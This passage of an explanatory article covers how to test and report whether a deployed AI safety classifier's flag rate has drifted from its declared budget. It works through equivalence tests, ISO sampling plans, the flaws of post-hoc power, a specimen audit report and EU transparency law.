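An analyst can conclude more from the flag count than from the test result alone. *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* explains that a nonsignificant p-value can't distinguish evidence for the starting hypothesis from no evidence at all. For example, 20 flags in 20,000 requests and 200 flags in 200,000 are both exactly on budget, and an ordinary test finds no deviation in either sample. But 20 flags are 0.70 times as likely at a rate of 0.12% as at 0.1%, while 200 flags are only 0.03 times as likely. The first sample therefore lowers the chance of drift from 30% to 23%, and the second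 lowers it to about 1%.

### The vaquita and the spotted owl

Conservation biologists met the same problem when they monitored rare animals. As a population shrinks, surveys find fewer animals, so the power to detect a decline falls. In *The Uses of Statistical Power in Conservation Biology* (1993), Barbara Taylor and Tim Gerrodette found that power was unacceptably low for the vaquita, a small porpoise that lives only in the Gulf of California, across the whole range of estimated population sizes. They concluded that governments should not wait to detect a decline before protecting a rare species.

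Taylor and Gerrodette's second case was the northern spotted owl, whose population an earlier analysis had judged stable. They calculated that if the owls had been declining by 4% a year, the chance of detecting it was at most 64% and probably closer to 13%. With 13% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, a test that found no decline would lower a 30% prior probability of decline only to 28%. The data therefore gave little reason to call the population stable.

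A low flag-rate budget, like a small population, leaves the analyst with few events to count. An operator can usually collect more traffic, but a biologist surveying vaquitas is limited by the number that exist.

### Showing that the rate is within a margin

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the true rate lies outside a stated margin around the budget. The analyst concludes that the rate lies inside the margin only if the data would be unlikely under that assumption. The margin can't be zero because, as *Through the looking glass* points out, showing exact equality would take an infinite sample. If the budget is a ceiling, the test is one-sided, and medical statisticians call it a non-inferiority test.

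Suppose the operator wants to show that the rate is less than 20% above budget. Write Δ for the margin, here 0.2. If the true rate sits exactly at the margin, the expected count is (1 + Δ)m, with a standard deviation of √((1 + Δ)m). To keep the risk of wrongly passing the classifier at 5%, the analyst passes it only if the count is no higher than

(1 + Δ)m − zα · √((1 + Δ)m),

where zα is 1.645. If the budget holds, the expected count is m, with a standard deviation of √m. For 80% power, the passing line must therefore be at

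m + zβ · √m,

where zβ is 0.842. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

m = (zα · √(1 + Δ) + zβ)² / Δ².

A 20% margin requires (1.802 + 0.842)²/0.04, or about 175, expected flags. With a budget of 0.1%, that takes 175,000 requests. In an exact calculation, the classifier passes with 185 flags or fewer, the risk of wrongly passing it is 4.3%, and the power is 79%.

The ordinary one-sided test for a 20% rise needs nearly the same traffic, about 165,000 requests. *Superiority and non-inferiority* describes the two calculations as symmetrical, since the first gives the sample size needed to exclude zero if there is a difference, and the second gives the size needed to exclude the margin if there is none. For yes-or-no outcomes, the sample sizes differ slightly because the standard errors are calculated differently.

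With too little data, however, the two tests fail in opposite ways. The next table uses exact one-sided 5% tests and a 20% margin.

| Requests | Ordinary test stays quiet at 0.12% | Non-inferiority test passes at 0.12% | Non-inferiority test passes at 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 82% | 3% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 42% | 4% | 57% |
| 500,000 | 0.5% | 5% | Over 99% |

With 20,000 requests, the ordinary test will probably miss the rise, so an operator who treats a non-significant result as a pass benefits from collecting little data. With the same number of requests, the non-inferiority test will probably fail a classifier that is exactly on budget, which gives the operator a reason to collect more. Its power also depends on the true rate. With 175,000 requests, it has only a 31% chance of passing a classifier that runs 10% above budget, although that rate is within the margin.

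The analyst can run the same test with a confidence interval, passing the classifier if the upper limit of a two-sided 90% interval is below 0.12%. A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, so it matches a one-sided 5% test. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses 95% intervals, which reduce the risk of wrongly passing to 2.5%. Using them here would raise the requirement from 175,000 requests to about 223,000.

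For example, 108 flags in 100,000 requests would not trigger an alarm, but the 90% interval runs from 0.091% to 0.127%. It contains both the budget and rates beyond the margin, so the audit is inconclusive.

With a large sample, the rate can be clearly above budget and still clearly inside the margin. In 500,000 requests, the ordinary test detects a rise at 538 flags or more, and the non-inferiority test passes at 559 or fewer. A count of 550 therefore shows a real rise that is smaller than the operator chose to tolerate.

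For a target, the usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one in each direction, and require both to pass. Donald Schuirmann analysed this method in 1987. It is equivalent to requiring the whole 90% interval to lie between 0.08% and 0.12%. If the true flag rate equals the budget, 80% power requires about 215,000 requests.

Faulty data can make either version pass when it shouldn't. The European Medicines Agency warns that poor trial conduct tends to make two treatments look more alike than they are, which increases the risk of falsely concluding that they are equivalent. A log that loses one flag in five would turn a true rate of 0.13% into an apparent 0.104%. In a drug trial, investigators can include a placebo group to check that the trial can detect a difference. Similarly, an operator can check that flags on seeded items reach the log.

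### Who should choose the margin

The margin largely determines how many expected flags the test requires. At the same error rate and power, a 50% margin requires about 33 and a 10% margin about 659, so an operator with little traffic has an incentive to choose a wide margin.

The European Medicines Agency tells drug developers that if a trial of feasible size can't exclude a relevant difference, they should acknowledge that rather than pick what it calls an "arbitrary achievable margin". The agency also wants the margin fixed in advance. It strongly discourages changing the margin later because a developer can hardly prove that the results didn't influence the change.

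Even an honest choice of margin involves judgement. *Superiority and non-inferiority* recommends the smallest difference that matters clinically, based on the opinions of clinicians and patients. According to *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, there is typically no clear consensus on what that difference is. In a 2010 draft, the US Food and Drug Administration expected developers to decide what fraction of an existing drug's effect a new one must preserve. EFSPI, a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, called this decision subjective and probably often poorly understood, and suggested that showing an effect over placebo should be enough.

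For a flag rate, the review team's spare capacity can justify a margin. If the team can handle 15% more flags, the margin can be 15%, and testing it takes about 302,000 requests. If customers or a regulator will rely on the result, the operator shouldn't set the margin alone, since the operator benefits from a pass. The operator and those relying on the result can agree on the margin when the operator declares the budget, before anyone has seen the counts.

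### ISO 2859-4

The International Organization for Standardization's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), part 4, gives sampling plans for checking declared rates in audits of products, records and processes. It covers defects and errors in general and doesn't mention classifiers. An inspector chooses the declared level and one of four levels of discriminatory ability, numbered 0 to III. The plan then specifies a sample size and the largest number of defects that does not contradict the declaration.

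The plans differ in their limiting quality ratio, which is the ratio of the actual rate to the declared rate at which the inspector has at most a 10% risk of failing to contradict the declaration. This is a minimum detectable ratio at 90% power. At levels I to III, the risk of contradicting a correct declaration is generally below 5%. Level 0 uses smaller samples and allows a risk of up to about 20%.

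The table gives the four plans for a declared rate of 0.1%, with flags in place of defects. ISO lists the risk and the ratio for level 0. The other risks and ratios, and the last column, come from the Poisson formula.

| Level | Requests | Most flags allowed | Risk of contradicting a correct declaration | Limiting quality ratio | Chance of detecting a 20% rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
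| 0 | 188 | 0 | 17.1% | 12.25 | 20% |
| I | 317 | 1 | 4.1% | 12.27 | 6% |
| II | 802 | 2 | 4.8% | 6.64 | 7% |
| III | 1,252 | 3 | 3.8% | 5.34 | 7% |

Level II was the default in the previous edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2002). To use it, an inspector draws 802 requests at random and contradicts the declared 0.1% if three or more are flagged. At the declared rate, the expected number of flags is 0.8. If the true rate is 0.66%, the inspector will contradict the declaration 90% of the time. If it is 0.2%, twice the budget, the inspector will miss the deviation 78% of the time. In the running example, a sample that doesn't contradict the declaration would lower the chance of drift from 30% to about 29%.

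ISO acknowledges this weakness and wants inspectors to report a quiet result as "we have not, in this limited sample, found strong evidence of nonconformance". However, under the decision rule in the 2020 edition, the inspector classifies a population as conforming whenever the sample doesn't contradict the declaration, which is the inference the recommended wording is meant to prevent. ISO also writes that the ideal ratio would be close to 1 but that no practical sample size could achieve it. That is true if a person has to inspect every item, but a large service can easily count flags in the 232,000 requests needed for a ratio of 1.2 at the same error rates.

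ISO rules out using Part 4 to decide whether to accept a lot (a batch of goods). Other parts of the standard cover that decision, in which a buyer and a supplier agree in advance on how to balance their risks. Part 4 mainly protects whoever made the declaration from a false contradiction, so a buyer who accepted every lot that passed would often accept poor ones. For the same reason, an operator shouldn't approve a new classifier for release just because it passes one of these plans.

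The procedures also don't apply when the declared level was estimated from a sample of the same population, so they can't be used for a budget that the operator obtained by measuring the flag rate on a sample of its own traffic.

### Why observed power adds nothing

After a quiet test, some analysts calculate its power as if the observed rate were the true rate. They treat high "observed power" as evidence that the budget holds. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended calculating power after an experiment, and showed why this fails. For a one-sided test with the normal approximation, let z be the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds its expected value. Then

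observed power = 1 − Φ(zα − z),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable is less than x standard deviations above its mean. The p-value is 1 − Φ(z), so each p-value corresponds to exactly one value of observed power. When the p-value is exactly 5%, observed power is 50%. If the test is quiet, the p-value is higher and the observed power is below 50%, so an analyst using this test can never find that it was quiet despite high observed power.

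Treating observed power as evidence for the budget also gets the comparison between samples backwards. With 100,000 requests, 102 flags give a p-value of 0.42 and observed power of 7%, while 110 flags give a p-value of 0.16 and observed power of 26%. By the usual argument, the second sample supports the budget more strongly, although its count is further from 100. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox. Although it criticizes how others use their article, Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) also describes observed power as often uninformative for a single test.

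Calculating power at a fixed deviation, such as 20%, avoids this circularity but doesn't turn the ordinary test into an equivalence test. Suppose an operator declares the rate acceptable when the test raises no alarm and has at least 90% power against a 20% rise. With 500,000 requests, 540 flags would trigger an alarm and prevent the declaration, even though the 90% interval ends at 0.116%, inside the margin. With ten million requests, a count less than 2% above budget would be enough to prevent it. Hoenig and Heisey point out that such a rule makes equivalence harder to show as the data improve, when it should become easier.

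### Does a confidence interval make power unnecessary?

Hoenig and Heisey go further and argue that once an analyst has a confidence interval, power calculations add nothing to the interpretation of the data. For example, if two audits of 100,000 requests find 85 and 120 flags, neither count is significantly different from the 0.1% budget in a two-sided 5% test. Both audits have the same power, with a minimum detectable ratio of about 1.29. But the upper limit of the 95% interval is 0.105% in the first audit and 0.143% in the second, so only the first rules out a 20% rise above the budget.

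The second audit also shows why the minimum detectable ratio isn't an upper limit on the true deviation. The test had about a 97% chance of detecting a rate of 0.143%, yet that rate is compatible with the 120 flags. In a blog post on the article, vgherard (2024) defends the detectable effect as a decent rough guide to uncertainty after a nonsignificant result, but agrees that the confidence interval is a better one.

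One reply is that this criticism doesn't cover every power calculation made after the data are in. Replication Index's *The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations* (2026) notes earlier warnings against extending the case against observed power to all post-hoc power analyses. For example, an outside reader may know that an operator examined 27,000 requests and found "no deviation", but not how many were flagged. The reader can't construct an interval without that count, but can calculate that the test had only about 20% power against a 20% rise.

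Power also describes how a decision rule performs over time. According to *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing to estimation*, researchers may act as if the tested hypothesis were true after a nonsignificant result only if they know roughly how often doing so would be a mistake, which depends on power. An operator who takes no action whenever the weekly test detects no deviation is following such a rule.

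For a single audit with a published count, the interval is a better guide than the power, because it is calculated from that count. For a recurring check, the operator needs both. If the check covers 27,000 new requests a week, each week's interval gives the rates compatible with that week's count, and the power gives the expected delay before an alarm. With a 20% chance each week of detecting a lasting 20% rise, the first alarm is expected after about five weeks.

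## What should a monitoring report state?

A monitoring report should give enough detail for a reader to redo the calculation and see how large a drift the check would probably have missed. Many evaluations leave out even a basic measure of uncertainty. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) found that 21 of the 28 reports of fairness results it examined gave single figures with no measure of variability. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) quote a workshop participant who called recording uncertainty in monitoring "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

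### The items and the errors they prevent

| Item | Fix in advance | Report afterwards | Error it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget | Rate, unit, population, date, target or ceiling | Any change, with its date | Comparing a rate per request with a rate per session |
| Classifier | Version, stage and threshold | Updates during the period | Mistaking an announced change for drift |
| Sample | Which log, which dates, what method, how many units | How many units the analyst received | Treating office hours or one customer as the whole service |
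| Count | What counts as one flag | Units and flags, as whole numbers | Hiding a handful of flags behind a percentage |
| Interval | Method and confidence level | The two limits | Picking the method that gives the preferred answer |
| Clustering | How to group requests | Estimated design effect | Treating 50 flags from one looping job as 50 independent flags |
| Tests | Number of tests and stopping rule | Every test, including unplanned ones | Stopping at a convenient moment |
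| Power | Minimum detectable ratio at a stated power | The new ratio, if the sample fell short | Taking a weak check's silence as evidence of no drift |
| Margin | Its width and who agreed to it | The verdict | Widening the margin until the classifier passes |
| Segments | Which products get their own test | Those with too few expected flags | Losing a small product's failure in the total |
| Missing data | How to treat gaps | Each gap and its size | Reading a logging failure as a fall in flags |
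| Limits | What the flag rate cannot show | Other evidence, such as seeded items | Taking a steady flag rate for steady detection |

A monitoring report should state the number of flags and the number of requests, because a percentage alone doesn't show how much evidence there is. One flag in 1,000 requests and 1,000 flags in a million both give a rate of 0.1%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.003% to 0.56% in the first case and from 0.094% to 0.106% in the second.

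Gaps in a log can look like drift. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must submit a record of each moderation decision to a public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found that X submitted almost nothing in the first 56 days of the second half of 2025, and that its median delay over the half-year was 31 days. Anyone who counted X's July records at the end of that month would have concluded that moderation had nearly stopped, when most of the records were late.

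Srivastava and Paul's fraud benchmark is a useful example for reporting on small segments. Where a detector can't see the evidence for a type of fraud, they report "n/a" rather than zero. They also warn that with about 30 sessions per type, each detection rate is uncertain by 19 percentage points either way, so readers should ignore smaller differences. Similarly, if a product has 2,000 sampled requests and no flags, the report should say there were too few requests to tell whether the flag rate had drifted, because readers could mistake "0%" for a finding.

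### What to fix before seeing the data

An analyst can often change the result after seeing the count, for example by switching from a Clopper-Pearson to a Wilson interval, widening the margin, moving to a one-sided test or leaving out an unusual week.

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compares 11 detectors for raising alarms in industrial plants, using data from a sodium test facility and a simulated chemical plant. Before seeing any results, Blakely set a false-positive budget of 0.1% and decided to report detection rates at that budget. He used the sampling schedule to convert the budget into daily false alarms. A detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so a 0.1% budget allows about three false alarms a day, and a 1% budget allows about 29. He didn't set a threshold for adequate detection, because he would have had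 to choose it after seeing the results.

Blakely points out that his budget caps the alarm rate, not the number of alarms. One detector scored whole windows of readings and produced about one score for every 20 from a detector that scored each reading. At the same 0.1% rate, it would raise about one false alarm a week instead of three a day. Similarly, if a service with a 0.1% flag-rate budget grows from one million requests a day to two million, its reviewers can receive 2,000 flags a day instead of 1,000 without a breach. An operator mainly concerned about reviewers' workload should therefore declare a daily count as well as a rate.

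Readers can check that the plan came first if the operator publishes it with a date, or gives it to an auditor, before anyone draws the sample. The analyst can still run other tests afterwards, as long as the report labels them as unplanned.

### Three verdicts

If a report can say only "alarm" or "no alarm", a precise check and a nearly useless one can end up with the same result. Three verdicts keep them apart:

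- **Deviation found**: the count is outside the range that the test allows under the budget.
- **Within the stated margin**: the whole 90% interval is inside the margin around the budget.
- **Not enough data to tell**: neither condition holds.

If the first two conditions both hold, which can happen with a large sample, the verdict should be "within the stated margin", but the report should still give the estimate.

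The next table shows which flag counts lead to each verdict. It assumes independent requests, a target of 0.1%, a margin of 20% either way and a two-sided 5% test.

| Requests | Deviation found | Within the margin | Not enough data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 11 or fewer, 30 or more | No count | 12 to 29 |
| 100,000 | 80 or fewer, 121 or more | 96 to 101 | 81 to 95, 102 to 120 |
| 500,000 | 433 or fewer, 560 or more | 434 to 559 | No count |

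A sample of 20,000 requests can never show that the flag rate is within the margin. This becomes possible at about 75,000 requests, but even a sample of 100,000 has only a 23% chance of showing it for a classifier that is exactly on budget.

One result in Blakely's study belongs under the third verdict. He compared two ways of generating the test data, using five runs of each, and found no significant difference. But with five pairs, his test can't produce a p-value below 0.0625, so no outcome could have been significant at the 5% level. He called the result a weak null, not a demonstration of equivalence.

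### A specimen report

Suppose an outside auditor receives a random sample of 20,000 requests from a service with a 0.1% target and finds 23 flags. A misleading one-line report might read:

> September flag rate 0.115%. No significant deviation from the 0.1% budget. The classifier is performing as declared.

A complete report on the same invented data could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
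| Verdict | Not enough data to tell |
| Budget | Target of 0.1% of all requests, declared 1 June 2026 |
| Margin | 20% either way (0.08% to 0.12%), agreed with customers on 1 June |
| Flag | One request blocked or rerouted by the final stage; a resent request counts again |
| Classifier | Version 4.2, same threshold throughout September |
| Sample | Simple random sample of 20,000 from the 1.4 million requests in the September log |
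| Count | 23 flags; 20 expected under the budget |
| Estimate | 0.115%; 95% interval 0.073% to 0.173%, 90% interval 0.079% to 0.163% (Clopper-Pearson) |
| Clustering | 23 flags from 23 sessions; design effect about 1, no adjustment |
| Tests | One two-sided 5% test, planned on 25 August; fixed sample size, no earlier looks |
| Power | 80% for a rise of 72% (minimum detectable ratio 1.72) or a fall of 55%; about 13% for a rise of 20% |
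| Segments | No separate verdict for the coding tool (2,400 requests) or the mobile app (1,100) |
| Missing data | Six-hour logging failure on 14 September; about 12,000 requests absent |
| Not shown | Share of misuse caught, accuracy of the flags, variation between months |
| Next step | Obtain the operator's full flag count, or sample 215,000 requests |

The figures and the claim about significance in the one-line version are correct. A classifier on budget would produce 23 or more flags in about 28% of such samples. But this doesn't show that the classifier is performing as declared, because the data are also compatible with a rate 70% above budget. A count of 23 is about 1.2 times as likely at a rate of 0.12% as at 0.1%. If the probability of a 20% rise was 30% before the sample, the count raises it to about 34%. The one-line report is therefore reassuring even though the count is weak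 evidence of a rise.

A headline saying that flags were 15% over budget would be just as misleading, since chance alone could easily explain the three extra flags.

The logging failure is too small to matter much. If the rest of the month was on budget, the classifier would have had to flag about 2.5% of the missing requests to raise September's rate to 0.12%.

### Guidance from AI evaluation and from medicine

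Recent guidance for AI evaluations covers most of the statistical items that a monitoring report should state. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, requires reports to give a measure of uncertainty and the confidence level for any interval. For full credit, they must also give the number of evaluation runs. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes questions about how evaluators chose the sample size and the minimum detectable effect, and whether they justified their false-alarm rate. It also covers how they handled multiple comparisons and optional stopping, which analyses they planned in advance, and whether they checked for clustering.

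*Best Practice* (2026), which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote for outside evaluators, recommends defining in advance what to measure and balancing statistical power against cost. It does not cover safeguard testing or the interpretation of results, and a flag-rate report needs both. In the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, participants said they lacked standards for monitoring AI systems after deployment.

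Medical research has separate guidelines for a study's plan and its results. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), SPIRIT-AI covers the protocols of clinical trials that test AI, and CONSORT-AI covers the trials themselves. STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, the closest medical equivalent of a labelled audit. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly sorts 33 guidelines into stages such as pre-registration, design, analysis and reporting.

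Medicine and auditing also offer more guidance on reporting null results. The European Medicines Agency requires a margin fixed in advance, and ISO uses cautious wording for audits that find nothing. Both practices directly address false assurance. Readers can get the same warning from a confidence interval, but only if they know which margin to compare it with.

A monitoring report should list every component of the uncertainty and give the basis for any stated confidence level, as NIST recommends for measurement laboratories. In the specimen, the interval covers sampling error but not variation between months, which could be larger. The report should state this omission because it affects whether a reader can conclude that the long-run rate has drifted.

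### What the law requires

The Digital Services Act comes close to requiring companies to publish such figures. Article 15, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires reports on automated content moderation to include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". The Act applies to intermediary services, such as hosting providers and social networks, so it covers a chatbot's safety classifier only if the chatbot counts as one.

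*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets templates and reporting periods. Companies must publish within two months of the end of each period and keep every version public for five years. They may correct errors or change their methods, but must mark the new version. These rules would also suit flag-rate reports, since fixed periods stop an operator from choosing a quiet month, and marking new versions lets readers see when a report has changed.

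An accuracy figure can be misleading when misuse is rare. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, criticise the law's term as vague and note that the share of correct decisions is unsuitable for such unbalanced data. In the earlier example of ten million requests, of which 1,000 were harmful, the classifier made 5,000 false flags and missed 100 harmful requests, so it was 99.95% accurate. It would have been 99.99% accurate if it had never flagged anything.

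An operator could publish the number of successful appeals next to its flag count, because the count alone can't show whether a rise comes from wrongful flags. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* examines a spike in Meta's enforcement actions that could have come from wrongful blocking or from other causes. Since the count couldn't settle this, the analysis looked at the number of appeals and how many succeeded.

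A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee usable data either. Trujillo and colleagues examined the first reports to use the EU templates, from eight large platforms, and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all of them. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Zornetta (2026) argues that disclosures must be independently verifiable, and considers the audits under Article 37 one of the Act's most significant innovations.

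### Cost, attackers and length

Rao and colleagues list financial cost and administrative burden among the barriers to monitoring. For flag rates, most of the cost comes from labelling. In Srivastava and Paul's payment data, one human review costs about $1, which is 143 times the median payment of $0.007. At that price, human review of all 20,000 requests in the specimen would cost about $20,000, whereas a program can count the 23 flags in the log for almost nothing. The operator can also reuse most of the plan from month to month. An outside evaluator who can afford only a small sample can still publish an honest report, but the verdict will often be "not enough data to tell".

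Some items in a report would help attackers more than others. An attacker who knows the exact threshold, or which product rarely flags a dangerous topic, knows where to try first. The overall flag rate is much less useful to them, and they can often see whether the classifier has blocked their own requests. An operator can therefore publish the budget, counts, interval and verdict, and give the threshold and the results by topic only to an auditor. If an audit finds a gap in detection, the operator can fix it before publishing the details. Figures for very small segments may also need to stay private, because they could reveal what a single customer is doing.

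Withholding details makes the public report harder to verify. To show that the threshold hasn't changed, the operator can publish a cryptographic hash of the classifier's settings, which is a short code that changes whenever the settings do. Adding random text to the settings file before computing the hash stops outsiders from finding the threshold by trial and error. An auditor with the file can confirm that it matches the published code.

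A report with 15 entries is too long for many readers, so the operator can publish the full table as a file and put a short summary at the top. For the specimen, two sentences are enough: "We found 23 flags in 20,000 requests, against 20 expected, which is not enough data to tell whether the rate is within 20% of its budget. This check would reliably detect only a rise of about 72% or more."
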